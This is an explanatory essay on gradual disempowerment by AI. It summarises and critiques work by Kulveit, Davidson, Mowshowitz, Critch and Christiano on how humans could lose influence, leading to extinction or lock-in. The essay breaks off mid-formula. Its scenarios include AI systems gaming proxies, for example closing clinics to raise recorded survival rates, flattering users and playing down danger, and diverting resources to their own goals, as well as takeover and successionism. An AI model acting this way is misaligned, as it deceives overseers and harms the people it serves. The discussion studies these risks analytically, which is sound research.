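# How a loss of human influence could lead to extinction or a permanently diminished future

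## What losing influence means and what counts as an existential catastrophe

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human work and judgement. Companies, governments and ordinary people hand over one task after another because an AI system does it better or more cheaply, and eventually people can no longer change the direction of their society. This does not require AI systems to rebel or conspire. Some researchers think it could end in human extinction, or in a future permanently worse than the one people could have had.

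Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). A version appeared later that year at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Most earlier writing on AI catastrophe dealt with deliberate misuse or AI systems that suddenly seize control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment, places the Kulveit paper's scenario in a class that replaces sudden takeover with slow decline.

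By late 2026 people were handing over tasks quickly. In October CBS News wrote in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that big technology companies seemed to release a new AI assistant almost daily, citing products from Meta, Google and OpenAI. People still own the companies, earn the wages and elect the governments, so this falls well short of the loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

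### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for whole societies as well as for machines. They consider an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want.

1. Economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with people today, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and their reliance on human labour and thought.
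3. If they come to rely less on people, both supports weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Firms that grow rich through automation, for instance, can spend the money on shaping the law.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and at the extreme they may be unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

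The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which buying coffee can illustrate. Coffee drinkers who boycott a brand over its treatment of farmers are steering the economy on purpose, which is explicit alignment. Most of the time, drinkers don't try to steer anything, and they still get their coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, drivers and baristas don't have to care about the drinkers. They supply the coffee mostly out of self-interest, because drinkers have money to spend, and drinkers have money mainly because they do work that somebody will pay for. This is implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60% for more than a century.

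Now suppose AI does the work at every stage. People stop earning wages, so the coffee drinker has less to spend and suppliers lose their reason to provide coffee. A boycott also loses its force, because a firm loses little revenue when a customer who has little to spend stops buying.

Governments also depend on people, because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens, whose part in politics tends to shrink as a result. The comparison is limited, since even a totalitarian state has always needed people to staff its police. The whole argument has a similar limit, because nobody has observed how a society behaves without implicit alignment. Kulveit and colleagues remark that this is also why implicit alignment is hard to appreciate.

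One system could keep another in check. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem elsewhere, because a state that used to need its citizens' taxes would instead provide their income, which would give it economic leverage over them.

### Why aligning each AI system is not enough

Much technical safety research aims at what Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls intent alignment. His *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He called this property "alignment" there and "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its competence. An assistant who buys apples for an employer, wrongly believing that the employer likes apples best, is still aligned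 in this sense. Christiano also set aside the problem of working out which aims are right.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that making every AI system do exactly what its operator asks would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because the combined effect of all the requests could still take society somewhere few people wanted to go. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives an example in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems and beats its rivals, so the rivals adopt them too. Some years later, a corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI, and the share price plummets because the AI had a much better strategy. No AI system in this example disobeys anyone, and the board still has the authority to overrule its AI, but it cannot afford the financial losses that would follow.

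Something similar may happen before machines work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the humans on those teams pick up distorted beliefs or act on values that are not really theirs, and the teams still outcompete unassisted people, important work drifts away from human values even though a human is nominally in charge of it.

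One objection 80,000 Hours lists is that the problem might solve itself, because if people avoid the other dangers of AI, they will have very capable AI systems to help them with this one. The objection has some force. The argument that people will lose influence depends on them failing to notice what is happening or failing to coordinate against it, and honest, capable advisers would help them notice and coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues themselves want someone to develop AI delegates that represent people's interests. But good advice does not remove the competition, since loyal advisers to two rival firms may each correctly report that their firm will go under if it alone stops automating. The objection therefore depends on whether better advice makes it easier for rivals to reach binding agreements, and there is little evidence either way.

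### Who loses influence, and to whom

Discussions of "disempowerment" often conflate three different events. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power from everyone. In power concentration, most people lose influence while a small group of people keeps or gains it, perhaps a government whose army no longer needs human soldiers. In gradual disempowerment, people in general slowly lose influence, eventually including owners and rulers, and nobody has to seize it.

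Bales (2024), a philosopher, makes much the same distinctions in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. In his version of the undramatic case, widespread AI has made the world too complex for people to understand or meaningfully shape. He also gives three accounts of what disempowered people would have lost. Domination means that someone holds illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation means that they can no longer build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species has lost its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

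Disenfranchisement and incapacitation can occur separately. A dictator with an army of obedient machines could dominate and incapacitate nearly everyone alive, but humanity would still not be fully disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would be making the decisions. Benevolent machines might instead run everything while people lived very well, which would be disenfranchisement without incapacitation. The difference matters for forecasting catastrophe because predicting what happens to powerless people under a dictator requires asking what the dictator wants, whereas in a world that no human controls, there is no human ruler whose aims could inform the prediction.

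The events can also follow one another. In the account by 80,000 Hours, the companies and politicians who adopt AI first gain power from it, and only later find that they do not understand the systems well enough to change course. Power concentration would then be a stage before a wider loss of human influence. It might instead be the final outcome, if the people at the top kept control of their AI systems.

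### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of lost influence. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms while their share of influence and resources shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. The paper discusses both for each of its three systems.

In the economy, relative disempowerment could look like a boom. Labour's share of output falls towards zero, but people live on investments, redistribution or a universal basic income, and their living standards may well rise. AI systems make more and more of the spending decisions, until almost all economic activity goes into uses such as computing infrastructure, for purposes no human chose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities even though their society's measured wealth is high, for example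 because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm. The comparison is slightly awkward, because the cattle get food and shelter but don't understand the system or have any say in it. This suggests that the boundary between relative and absolute disempowerment is not sharp.

Relative cultural disempowerment resembles the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures remain marginal within the states they live in. Human culture as a whole could flourish in the same way beside a much larger machine culture. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can neither follow the dominant culture nor benefit from it, or when it harms them. In the past, ideologies that ruined their believers were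 limited because they ran short of people to sustain and spread them. That limit would disappear if AI systems could do so instead.

In a state with relative disempowerment, elections go on, crime falls and public services improve. Politicians rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to tell them what the law is, and protest stops working because the government no longer needs the protesters' cooperation. Under absolute disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival, manages its citizens as a possible threat, and governs them through rules they cannot understand without help from AI.

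It is less clear how bad the relative versions would be. Kulveit and colleagues call the economic version an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level, but they write that the cultural version is "not obviously bad in and of itself". Whether either could amount to an existential catastrophe depends on what that term includes.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

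In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the damage must be permanent, Bostrom's example of a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would not qualify. It would be extremely horrible, but humanity could eventually recover from it.

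Bostrom sorted such disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops much further. In a shriek, it does develop, but only into a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation evolves gradually and irrevocably until the things people value have all but vanished. Gradual disempowerment most resembles a whimper, and Kulveit and colleagues cite that part of Bostrom's paper as a forerunner of their own.

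Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced these names with four others: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The most relevant here is flawed realisation, in which humanity attains something close to the best technology possible, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix the flaw afterwards. "Dismally" means that only a small part of the possible value ever comes about, and Bostrom thinks the possible value is very large. A billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years would make 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length, and his lower bound for biological humans spread across the reachable universe is 10<sup>34</sup> years of life. Even a pleasant future can therefore achieve only a tiny fraction of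 what was possible.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He names three forms: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which there is no recovery, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. All three involve lock-in, a state of affairs that is very unlikely ever to change back once reached.

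"Humanity" has an unusually wide meaning in these texts. Bostrom uses it for all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Ord, quoted in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, also includes any new kinds of moral agent that people create. Under these definitions, the end of *Homo sapiens* would not automatically be an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that, from an impartial standpoint, replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe if the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter.

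Greaves also raises a difficulty about permanence. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and looks certain to last forever, but might still fall. If the definition depends on how much value the future actually loses, nobody alive at the time can know whether an existential catastrophe has happened. Greaves therefore leans towards a definition based on expected value, in which the catastrophe occurs when the reasonable expectation of a good future collapses. This definition suits gradual disempowerment better, although a slow process may have no single event that marks the loss.

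Under any of these definitions, three outcomes need separate treatment: extinction, survival in misery, and comfortable survival without influence. As an example of the second, Bostrom describes a small population surviving in a wrecked ecosystem while great technology goes unused, and he expects general agreement that this would be an existential catastrophe unless somebody reversed it. The third outcome is disputed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts it as a separate existential endpoint, even if people are healthy and prosperous, but only if humanity has permanently lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions to machines does not meet that standard while people can still replace the machines or revise the arrangement. 80,000 Hours notes that some versions of a world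 without human influence could look like a utopia, and whether it would be a catastrophe at all is partly a question about values.

In their abstract, Kulveit and colleagues treat the permanent disempowerment of humanity as itself the existential catastrophe. In their executive summary, they go further and write that it could plausibly lead to "human extinction or similar outcomes", because the loss would be global and permanent and human flourishing takes a large amount of resources. The second claim needs much more support than the first, because anyone who makes it has to explain why people without power would also die. Critics complain that the argument leaves this step out.

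## The argument from lost influence to catastrophe and its missing last step

Kulveit and colleagues devote most of their paper to how people would lose influence and very little to how that loss would lead to deaths. They cover this last step in two sentences of their sixth claim and one sentence of the executive summary, where they infer possible extinction from the resources that humans need to flourish.

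Besides competition for land and energy, the paper's section on the economy mentions that markets might stop maintaining supply chains that people need to survive, but it does not estimate how likely either is. The paper's most explicit passage about the last humans dying is a quotation from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who lists pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as possible causes. The abstract of the later conference version, *Position*, does not mention extinction, and the 80,000 Hours profile mentions it only as the extreme case.

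Flourishing takes far more resources than survival, so people could lose most of their resources, and any chance of flourishing, without dying out. Humanity survived for most of its history on a tiny fraction of today's wealth. Extinction would require resources to fall below subsistence for everybody, including people in remote places and people with rich protectors. Sienicki and Sienicki note more generally that human populations are dispersed, live in varied circumstances and can adapt. Anyone arguing that extinction would follow therefore has to explain why survival, adaptation and outside intervention would all fail.

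### The argument as five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs at least five premises:

1. All humans lose influence, including the people who run governments and AI companies.
2. Institutions that no longer depend on people stop serving them.
3. Some process then takes away what people live on, or closes off the best futures.
4. Nobody can stop this process, or nobody who can is willing to.
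5. The result is permanent.

A loss of human influence would lead to extinction if it deprived people of what they need to survive. If it only closed off the best futures, people would survive but with their potential curtailed, which is also a kind of existential catastrophe.

Evidence that AI makes most decisions would not show that everyone has lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, among other things, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, AI's share of GDP and the complexity of legislation. All three could rise even if a few owners could still redirect their AI systems whenever they liked. Better evidence would be whether a minister or chief executive who tries to overrule the AI systems succeeds.

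The claim that institutions stop serving people they don't need rests mainly on history. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth. If Duvenaud is right, states will probably treat people worse as they need them less, though history offers few clean tests of this.

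The missing step has to include a specific activity that would do the damage and an estimate of how strongly incentives favour it. A case for extinction must also include physical quantities, such as how much land, food and energy people need and how much of each would remain. People might be unable to stop the activity, for example if they faced an automated police force, or the few who could stop it might not want to. Duvenaud compares this to the approach of a world war and to companies growing more bureaucratic, which people can see happening and still fail to prevent. Rivals do sometimes reach agreements, so these two examples are only weak evidence that people would fail. Permanence needs a separate argument, because people might hand over nearly all their influence and still be able to take it back.

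The argument has five premises, so its conclusion can be less likely than any one of them. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a chance of about 17% (0.7<sup>5</sup>). At 90% each, it would be about 59%. These figures are only illustrations, but they show why it matters whether the premises support one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce each other, which is a reason to assign high probabilities to the later premises once the earlier ones hold.

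### Whether the people at the top would lose power too

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has studied how AI could enable coups, doubts that everyone would lose influence. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few people. He had not heard of a version that avoided both and was about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup.

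Davidson accepts much of the argument, including that power could pass to a few capital owners, executives and officials once states no longer need their citizens' work. But he objects that the paper gives little reason to think these people would then lose power too. Perhaps dozens of people control the few leading countries and AI companies. If alignment is solved, each of them can have a truthful superintelligent assistant that warns them of what is coming. Davidson finds it hard to see concretely how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would end up disempowered.

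He has the same trouble with the claim that people would be harmed. He wants examples of harmful activities that incentives strongly favour, such as polluting heavily or no longer producing food, and some analysis of how strong those incentives would be. When he thinks through concrete cases, the pressure seems weak to him compared with the opposing influence of aligned AI, the formal powers of office, and human wealth, which would keep earning income after wages disappeared.

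Davidson also expects coordination to be fairly easy. Governments can regulate companies, and the leading states are few enough to deal with one another repeatedly. This is an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating in any one round, but cooperation can last because the other side can retaliate in the next. Even if cooperation broke down, leaders could wait in a bunker or have their brains scanned while their AI delegates fought, and later take control of whatever the delegates had won.

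The most distinctive version of gradual disempowerment needs AI systems aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to look after people's interests. Davidson suspects that this middle state would not last. The process takes years, during which people could set millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human. If the systems worked honestly, each generation would be better aligned than the last. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He allows that a middling misalignment might persist, or that people might solve the technical problem and then choose not to build truthful AI.

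Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He does not derive this ratio from a model. Someone who put 20% on those other outcomes would put about 2% on this one, which is not negligible for an existential catastrophe. One of the paper's co-authors made a similar point in reply, saying that a risk can be worth considering even if it is less plausible than the leading ones. Davidson agreed and qualified his wording.

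### How everyone might lose influence anyway

Davidson then tried to build the best version of the scenario himself. He left out any stage in which a small elite holds all the power, because he could not see how such an elite would then lose it. His scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, several geopolitical blocs with their own AI, and hundreds of firms adapting AI products for particular markets. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned, and anyone who deploys them gains a large advantage over anyone who doesn't.

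Culture then changes so that people can justify what they are already doing. People come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend some resources on aims of their own, even aims that people consider worthless. Many adopt successionism, the view that it is acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Many say they don't care what happens 20 years from now. People prefer AI products that play down the danger, and companies increasingly stop offering truthful ones because those make the companies look bad. People who see the problem tend to use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

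By the end, anyone who wants to compete has to deploy AI systems that pass on a tiny bit of value and divert more than 99% to the systems' own goals. Humanity wastes its cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach.

Leaders in this world don't coordinate, for three reasons. Hundreds of people would have to agree, and some refuse to deal with others whose ideology or past conduct they can't forgive. Each country's AI would also need to inspect the training data and code of the other's AI to check that it will keep a promise, but neither country will give an uninspected foreign AI that access. Finally, the leaders have only weak selfish reasons to act, because they aren't going to die and would lose only the distant future.

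That last reason works only if the catastrophe is a wasted future. Extinction is harder to believe than curtailed potential in Davidson's version, because he thinks people would be more likely to see it coming and try hard to stop it. He can imagine extinction after many decades in which successionism spreads and countries come to think it worth racing to preserve "their" AI, or in which people treat any warning as a personal attack. In the discussion under the post, he adds that AI advisers seem more likely to give too little warning of a much worse future than of everyone's death.

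Davidson also considered a version of the story in which the alignment problem is solved. Companies that could build truthful AI might not sell it, because customers prefer flattery. The companies might then deceive themselves about what they were selling, until even their owners had no truthful AI to consult. The few people who still cared about the truth could instruct AI systems to protect their share of the world's wealth. But if that share were below 1%, or if a vote decided what to do with the stars, most of the value could still be lost. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still doubts it, because AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, that truthfulness may carry over to other matters, and a company's employees have strong reasons to want honest answers.

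### Whom an institution's AI would serve

Jan Kulveit, who is listed first on the 2025 paper, answered Davidson with rough notes. Part of their disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit does not think the scenario needs misaligned AI if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts among those wants without egregious errors. He agrees that the scenario requires a failure of alignment if the word means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after ideal reflection, or that AI safety is solved.

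The more substantial part concerns who controls a state or a large company. Kulveit doesn't think dozens of people run these organisations. In his view, the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the organisation, and he expects its AI systems to serve the organisation's interests too. His example is the United Kingdom, where officials still collect taxes in the name of His Majesty. Centuries ago the king had a large say in those taxes and could spend the money, but now he can't.

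Kulveit presents a dilemma for anyone who expects aligned AI to keep leaders in power. If the US government's AI systems serve the government as a whole, humans end up approving decisions that they do not really make. If the systems instead serve one person, such as the president, the country has gone from a republic to a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight.

In reply, Davidson asked what would make a government's AI serve the state rather than its leaders, to the point of disempowering them, and why the leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Davidson also asked why an AI that did serve the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, which include protecting its people.

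Kulveit's dilemma identifies a real tension. A government AI that no president could turn to private ends would be good protection against a coup, but it would also take control away from the president. But his two options are not the only ones. An AI could answer to ministers, legislators and judges who check one another, much as officials do now. Kulveit would presumably say that these people would end up approving whatever the AI decided, but that is a prediction about how well they could supervise it, and it does not follow from the AI being loyal to the state. Davidson's last question seems harder to answer, because even if every leader became a figurehead, the state would harm its people only if its goals had changed or it pursued them badly.

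Another participant in the discussion also objected to the comparison with kings, pointing out that British kings did not lose power in a subtle, seamless way. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was replaced by a monarch who accepted less power. After Louis XVI was also executed in France, British kings gave up the rest of their powers when Parliament asked. On this reading, the parallel would be a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by surrender in others. The power the kings lost also went to other people, so the case shows that someone can keep an office after losing control of it, but not that humans in general can lose control.

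Leaders could also lose power by trading it away. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines a leader who accepts being rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which an AI takes over and does as it pleases. Each such bargain puts pressure on other leaders, who need power in the short term to have any later. Davidson objected that a leader with aligned AI could hand over to a system that represented the leader's interests. The co-author replied that the safe system may perform much worse than the unsafe one, in which case competition could stop people from using a solution they already have. This mechanism is concrete, and it would apply to heads of state as well as everyone else. How often leaders would take the bargain depends on the size of the performance gap.

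Duvenaud himself thinks the most likely course is mixed: people's influence weakens gradually until much of the military is automated, and then somebody takes power quickly, in a coup or through some odd new kind of cartel government. He also expects governments to keep fully obedient AI for themselves and leave citizens with restricted versions that won't help them organise against the state. Both predictions help explain why ordinary people could not resist. They also come close to Davidson's view that power would end up with a few people. Duvenaud replies that the same loss of control could happen through business as usual, without a coup.

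### Resistance and conflict

Davidson asks why leaders would let their power slip away, and Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, asks the same about everyone else. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he argues that Kulveit and colleagues model only positive feedback, meaning effects that reinforce the drift, and leave out negative feedback, in which the harm that AI causes provokes people to slow it down. In their model, he thinks, society therefore slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he considers implausible.

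Jedlička cites historical examples of opposition. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in protest against power looms, and in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s people destroyed threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar opposition in strikes over AI in the creative industries, hunger strikes against AI development and attempts to poison training data. The workers whom AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, and a resistance movement of people who have lost work or autonomy.

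Jedlička also does not expect the loss of influence to be global. The European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, and he expects AI to spread through them at different speeds and with different results. Fear of advanced AI could also change events before the technology arrives. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's anticipation of AI becomes powerful enough to redirect its development. Predicting gradual disempowerment could therefore help to prevent it.

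The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues consider checks on the drift, including taxes, regulation and democratic reform, and argue that many of them would shift the problem elsewhere or give way to competition. But their whole argument depends on the claim that revolt would fail, and they defend that claim in only a few sentences, mostly by suggesting that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down.

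The historical cases offer limited reassurance, however. Jedlička writes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. He concedes that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order and even fix a society's path permanently, and that some futures may still end in disempowerment. His examples show that people resist, but not that they win. Timing probably matters a great deal, because strikers have leverage while employers need them, and people would lose that leverage if AI could do their work. Resistance could stop the process early on but might achieve nothing twenty years later.

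### Whether competition alone would kill people

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than the paper and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long. He adds a seventh claim to the paper's six: people will increasingly set up AI systems to act autonomously, because systems that wait for human approval lose to systems that don't.

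His argument begins with a world where everyone has a superintelligent AI that obeys only its user. The best way to get a certain outcome is to give the AI that goal and let it gather resources freely. People who insist on supervising their AI lose to those who don't. Soon people make few decisions at any level, while the AI systems compete with one another, often for simple goals such as making the most money. Most humans then "cannot provide outputs that justify the physical inputs to sustain them", and the land, energy and matter that keep them alive go to other uses.

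The economist Tyler Cowen objected that AI systems in rival countries are unlikely to collude against people, and that checks and balances among them would probably last. Mowshowitz replies that the danger does not require collusion, and that rivalry among AI systems makes it worse. If they are all competing, no AI is in charge either, so none of them can stop the competition. He compares people's position to that of monkeys, which survive because many humans want them to and have the means to keep them alive, not because of checks and balances among humans.

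The argument explains how people could lose control while every AI follows its instructions, but following instructions may not count as solving alignment. If an owner tells an AI to make as much money as possible, and it keeps doing so while the owner starves, it is following the instruction but failing the person who gave it. Davidson would probably call that AI misaligned.

Mowshowitz's argument does not fully explain why people would die. Those who don't earn their keep can still survive if someone else is willing to support them, as children, pensioners, pets and the monkeys do. If AI systems began by serving human users, many of them would have goals that include keeping those users alive. The argument therefore requires competition fierce enough to eliminate any system that spends resources on people. Whether competition would be that fierce depends on how much supporting people would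 take. An AI that gave up half its resources to support humans might well lose to its rivals, but one that gave up a millionth would be barely affected. Mowshowitz does not estimate the amount, and Davidson thinks that keeping everyone now alive would take very few resources.

Goodwill could also disappear without any competition. Duvenaud suggests that the resources needed to support one "legacy human" could instead simulate perhaps millions of virtual beings who seem more sympathetic and morally better, so supporting the human would come to look irresponsible. A reply to Davidson similarly predicts that, because there are so many possible forms of successionism, any given oligarch or government would probably find at least one more attractive than paying for ordinary humans.

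These are guesses about the future values of people and machines. A single protector with enough land and energy, and enough strength to keep them, could preserve a human population after all the others had lost interest. Mowshowitz and Duvenaud give reasons why a particular protector might give up, but humans would go extinct only if every protector gave up or was defeated.

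## How people could be neglected in a wealthy automated economy

People could keep their homes, savings and legal rights and still be neglected, if the farms, waterworks, drug factories and repair crews that keep them alive gradually stopped serving them because suppliers could earn more by serving machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen unevenly, with goods that use a lot of physical resources becoming more expensive first and some necessities later becoming effectively unavailable. Products that mostly take thought to make could meanwhile be cheap, so someone who couldn't get a water pump repaired might still have endless entertainment in virtual worlds.

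### How automated companies could stop needing people

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, includes a fictional story about a "production web" of automated companies. Critch's earlier *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is a set of stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction but no single person or machine is the cause.

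The production web begins with software that analyzes a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them, and it soon replaces many managers and some chief executives. Another version does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Life improves in almost every country because goods become cheaper, and some workers who lose their jobs get enough severance pay to retire.

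Automated companies then start to prefer trading with one another, because they negotiate and deliver faster. Companies that insist on keeping human workers can't match their prices and go out of business. Eventually the automated companies can get everything they need from one another. Materials companies supply manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given a site, electricity and a few 3D printers. Property, construction, utility and freight companies provide everything else the manufacturers need, and buy machines from them in return. The group still sells people many cheap products, but it no longer needs human workers or customers.

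The harm comes late in the story. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content, and auditors can't follow the companies' records. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people rely on the companies for their basic needs and can't stop them. The companies have no commercial reason to protect people, so less and less of what they do benefits people, and they eventually damage the environment people live in. Even in the best ending, people manage to shut the companies down but then face decades of hardship and possibly famine.

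Critch and Russell make a good case that such a loop could form, but a weaker one that the companies in it would abandon people. A company that can survive without human customers still has a reason to sell to anyone with money. And if each company's AI served its shareholders, profits would go to people, who would spend some of the money on food and housing. In the story, the AI systems instead learn a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status by imitating business leaders. This looks like a failure to align each company's AI as well as a failure of the companies to coordinate.

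Critch argues that competition favours organisations that use their resources only to acquire more. A company that pays its owners dividends grows more slowly than one that reinvests everything. As with Mowshowitz's competing AI systems, the size of the disadvantage depends on how much is given away. Suppose two companies start at the same size and each earn a return of 20% a year, but only one reinvests everything. If the other pays out 5% of its earnings, it grows by 19% a year, and after 50 years the first company is only about 1.5 times as large. If it pays out half, the first company is nearly 80 times as large.

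### Critch's forecast of extinction

In 2024 Critch called this process "extinction by industrial dehumanization". He distinguished industries that machines need, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, from industries that serve only people, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment. Once AI has automated the industries that machines need, they can keep growing while those that serve only people shrink.

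Critch gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He estimated about a 35% chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first AI systems with general, human-level abilities. He assigned a further 50% to industrial dehumanization after that stage, with 40 of those 50 percentage points falling between 2030 and 2040 and the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. His figures imply that if humanity survived the first danger, which he thought had a 65% chance of happening, it would still have about a 77% chance of dying out later (50 divided by 65).

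These numbers are Critch's own judgements, and he does not derive the 50% from a model. Part of his reasoning concerns successionism. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate an economy that no longer serves humans, and to gain power from it until AI replaces them too. After talking with hundreds of colleagues, he believes that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel fine about causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. Even if this informal sample from one profession were representative, at least 90% of people would not share the attitude. For the forecast to come true, a small minority's economic advantage would have to overcome everyone else's votes, laws and armies.

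Critch wants people to protect the industries that serve them, and he co-founded a health-care company partly for this reason. He thinks companies that make money by looking after people will lobby for policies that keep people alive.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine robots with legal rights joining the workforce in 2030 and soon becoming the world's main producers and consumers. People become a minority of both customers and voters. In one region after another, farming earns less than covering the same land with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Once farming has been abandoned worldwide, most of the remaining people die within a few years from starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

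This story combines neglect with competition for land. The farmers starve because they lose their fields as well as their customers. If they had lost only their customers, they could still grow food for themselves and their neighbours. Neglect alone would therefore be much more dangerous to city dwellers who own nothing productive than to people with land, water and tools, and it would be unlikely to kill everyone.

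### How good statistics could hide neglect

People might also fail to notice neglect because the official figures kept improving. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argues that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure over short periods. An AI system can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever raises the score. Trial and error works much less well for a goal such as helping someone live a good life, because nobody can quickly check the result. Institutions therefore rely on proxies, measurable substitutes for what they want. For example, police forces track reported crimes, but they can lower that number by discouraging reports instead of preventing crime.

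A health system could drift in the same way. Suppose a government tells an AI system to raise the survival rate of registered patients. At first the system schedules operations better and detects infections earlier, so more people live. When the easy improvements run out, it starts closing clinics in remote areas, which raises the rate because frail patients there drop off the register. If a million patients have a 98% survival rate and the system removes 10,000 whose rate is 50%, the recorded rate rises to about 98.5%, even though nobody's health has improved and the people who most need care are no longer counted.

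Officials could fix this by counting everyone who lives in the area. Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while. But as the system grows more complicated, people can no longer design the fixes themselves and have to hand that job to AI systems, which also pursue measurable targets. He expects these targets to diverge from what people want, until corporations earn most of their profits through manipulation, extortion and theft.

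Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, observes that AI does not directly cause extinction in this part of Christiano's account, so the outcome would be an existential catastrophe only if it led to lock-in. The account also assumes that people have failed to solve intent alignment. A health AI that was trying to do what the government wanted would report that closing the clinics had left patients without care. Drift towards proxies therefore explains how neglect could go unnoticed when AI systems are somewhat misaligned, but explains it less well when they are honest and competent.

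### Why serving fewer people could cost more per person

Some services cost nearly the same to run no matter how many people use them. If a service has *N* buyers, a fixed cost *F*, and an additional cost *c* per buyer, it must charge each buyer *F*/*N* + *c* to break even.

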